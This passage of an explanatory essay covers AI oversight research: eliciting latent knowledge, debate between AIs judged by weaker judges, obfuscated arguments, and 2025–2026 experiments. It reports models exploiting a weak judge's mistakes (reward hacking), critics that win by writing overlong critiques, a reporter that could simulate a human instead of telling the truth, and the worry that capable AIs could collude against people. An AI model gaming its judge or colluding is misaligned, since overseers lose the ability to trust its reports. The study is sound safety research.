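| Have someone tamper with the vault on purpose and supply the answers | She knows what she did, even if onlookers don't | The reporter could simulate a very thorough person, who would still miss tricks based on physics that nobody knows |
| Use AI assistants to teach people more science | People could recognise more kinds of tampering | Training may discover things far more cheaply than assistants can explain them |
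| Have people adopt the machine's own model of the world | They could then predict as well as it does | The model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Prefer the simplest reporter | The translator doesn't need a whole model of human thought | Translation from a very large predictor may be more complicated than that model |
| Prefer the reporter that computes least | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Looking things up in a huge predictor may take longer than simulating a person |
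| Penalise inconsistent answers | A simulator might report tampering in one scene but miss it in a nearly identical one | It could learn to keep its story consistent |

A remedy that fails in an imagined case might still work on real systems. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear that methods that work on today's AI could suddenly fail as it improves. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution meeting this standard exists, and they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. They had worked on the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and in May 2025 David Matolcsi was still describing obstacles in the centre's research agenda in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*.

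Natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into text, are a practical attempt at something similar. Their main training doesn't depend on whether people agree with the text, which removes one incentive to simulate a human observer. However, their earlier training on a language model's descriptions may create some of the same incentive.

### Two machines and a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as another way to get help from a system that people can't check directly. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, picks the winner. Developers train both AIs to win, hoping that it is easier to win with the truth.

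An accountant could use a debate between two AIs, Alice and Bob, to check the total of 1,048,576 invoices without adding them all up. Alice states the total, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must then give a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the accountant checks that the two subtotals add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds, the accountant has done 20 additions and the AIs are arguing about a single invoice, which she can read.

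Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, to show which problems a judge can settle with the help of a debate. A judge with limited time who checks one written argument can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs. If the judge hears debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

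### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about the invoices because he could tell which half was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when he can't. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test which shows that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which, and he loses if he picks a range without a factor. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments also appeared in earlier experiments, although nobody had designed the experiments to produce them.

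Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob only estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

In a simplified version with one false claim in ten, Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, and gives almost no chance to Alice's main claim that the number is prime. Alice can't find the false claim either, so she picks one at random and says that 90 per cent is too low. If the claim is true, she gains the difference between 1 and 0.9. If it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets:

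0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She therefore gains nothing from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version, in which Bob can find estimates that Alice can't profit from disputing on average, and he doesn't need much more computation than she does.

The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. Alice can be sure of winning when she is right only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is fairly small.

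Suppose 200 of 300 studies found that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that *ρ* is 4 here, so if each study has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrong. But if an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps, *ρ* is 1,000. With the same 0.1 per cent chance of error in each step, the conclusion's chance of being wrong could be as high as 100 per cent.

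An argument that the microbe is safe might be fragile in this way if it depended on each of 1,000 species being unaffected. Bob could defeat the argument even if it were correct, so people would reject a good plan rather than accept a bad one.

The proof also assumes that people judge the final step correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected the proof once, after some of them found that an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong.

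### How well judges do

In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but it helped much less when everyone had the same information.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested non-experts on little-known scientific subjects, such as mirror life (life built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI argued for either the true or the false statement and answered questions, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

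Debate helped the judges, but their accuracy was still poor. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and tossing a coin would produce at least 53 right answers about 9 per cent of the time. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Combining the judges' answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. AI judges were more accurate to begin with but didn't reliably benefit from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though chance could explain that fall.

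Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model proposed solutions to coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with them, and the weaker model judged them. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings of models and made no difference in two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. With only five pairings, this is more a hypothesis than a rule. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the related point that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

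Debate may matter more in training, because a model rewarded by a weak judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge soon approved more solutions even as fewer were correct. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 without one, and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answers.

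But when critics had no length limit, they learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for good criticism.

All these researchers knew the right answers and could count the judges' mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, so it couldn't measure judges' accuracy. Accuracy couldn't be measured for the microbe either, because nobody would know the right answer.

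Yudkowsky also objects that very capable AIs set against each other could agree to cooperate at people's expense. Debate discourages this by making one side lose when the other wins, but these experiments weren't designed to test whether that would be enough.

Christiano and colleagues argue that even a perfect form of debate wouldn't solve their problem. Debate can reveal only what the debaters can break into steps that people can follow, and there may be no such steps behind Marta's *u*.

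### What people still judge

Neither method requires anyone to understand the mechanism. Someone who asks about the diamond doesn't have to learn how the vault works. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate over a large piece of software narrows to which version of a library is installed, which a judge can look up. In both methods, people apply their own concepts only to an outcome or a disputed step.

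People still have to decide what to ask, since even an honest reporter might not mention harm to plankton if every question was about fish. A debate over whether the plan is beneficial would also have to break "beneficial" down into claims a judge can settle, such as whether any fishery would lose a tenth of its catch. Two people might break it down differently and reach opposite verdicts from the same facts.

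A concept can help people judge consequences even if it is wrong about how the world works. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses answering questions from people who wrongly believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say that miasma was present if the guests caught flu, but not if someone poisoned them. People could then use the answer to tell an ordinary outbreak from a crime.

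It is harder to judge whether a future is beneficial when people can't describe it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that nobody needs to make that judgment today. People could ask only simple questions about the near future, such as whether they will be alive, healthy and free to change course, and leave harder questions to their future selves. Those future selves could do the same, and later generations might develop concepts that we lack.

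This works only if nothing corrupts people's judgement along the way. In one example, a woman watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant manipulator has chosen for her. Five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips, and sees nothing wrong with how she reached that decision. Plain questions about her health and safety wouldn't reveal the problem.

If an advertisement made someone enthusiastic about paperclips, Christiano and colleagues would compare her with versions of herself who had seen other advertisements. If 999 out of 1,000 would find the paperclips pointless, the AI shouldn't treat her enthusiasm as a reason to make more of them. Christiano and colleagues accept that predicting what all these versions would think may be an unsolved problem. The majority could also be wrong. For instance, if most of the atmospheres she might have breathed slowly drove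 people mad, most versions of her would be mad.

Familiar concepts are therefore better for rejecting a plan than for approving one. People know enough to refuse if an honest reporter says that the microbe will poison the fish they eat. But if it says that every fishery will survive while the sea changes in ways they have no concepts for, they know only that the plan avoids the harms they thought of.

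### When to decline

How much that uncertainty matters depends on whether people can undo the plan. Suppose half the plans a judge reviews are harmful, and she correctly judges 58 per cent of the good plans and 58 per cent of the harmful ones, roughly the accuracy of people who had read a debate. Of every 100 plans she approved, 42 would be harmful. That error rate might be tolerable for plans that people can reverse within a week, but not for plans to release microbes that nobody can remove from the sea.

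Waiting can also do harm. Suppose a machine designed a drug that nobody understood, and the patients it was meant for would otherwise die within a month. A doctor could reasonably offer it to those who wanted it, since they would have little to lose and any harm would stop with them. The case for refusing is strongest when the harm could be large, would spread to people who never agreed to the risk, and would appear too late to reverse. The microbe meets all three conditions. Another ten years of plastic would be bad, but people could still release the microbe later.

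One organisation's refusal may achieve little if another goes ahead. Yudkowsky makes this point about dangerous AI systems, and Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to build AI that acts on plans people can't follow. The bank with the readable model had a similar problem when its rival used *u*. To be effective, a refusal to release the microbe would have to bind every country that has a coast and a laboratory.

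People can also ask the system for a different plan, such as machines that catch plastic at the mouths of rivers. These would probably collect less plastic than the microbe would eat, but biologists could count the fish on either side of the first machine and have it removed if the numbers fell.
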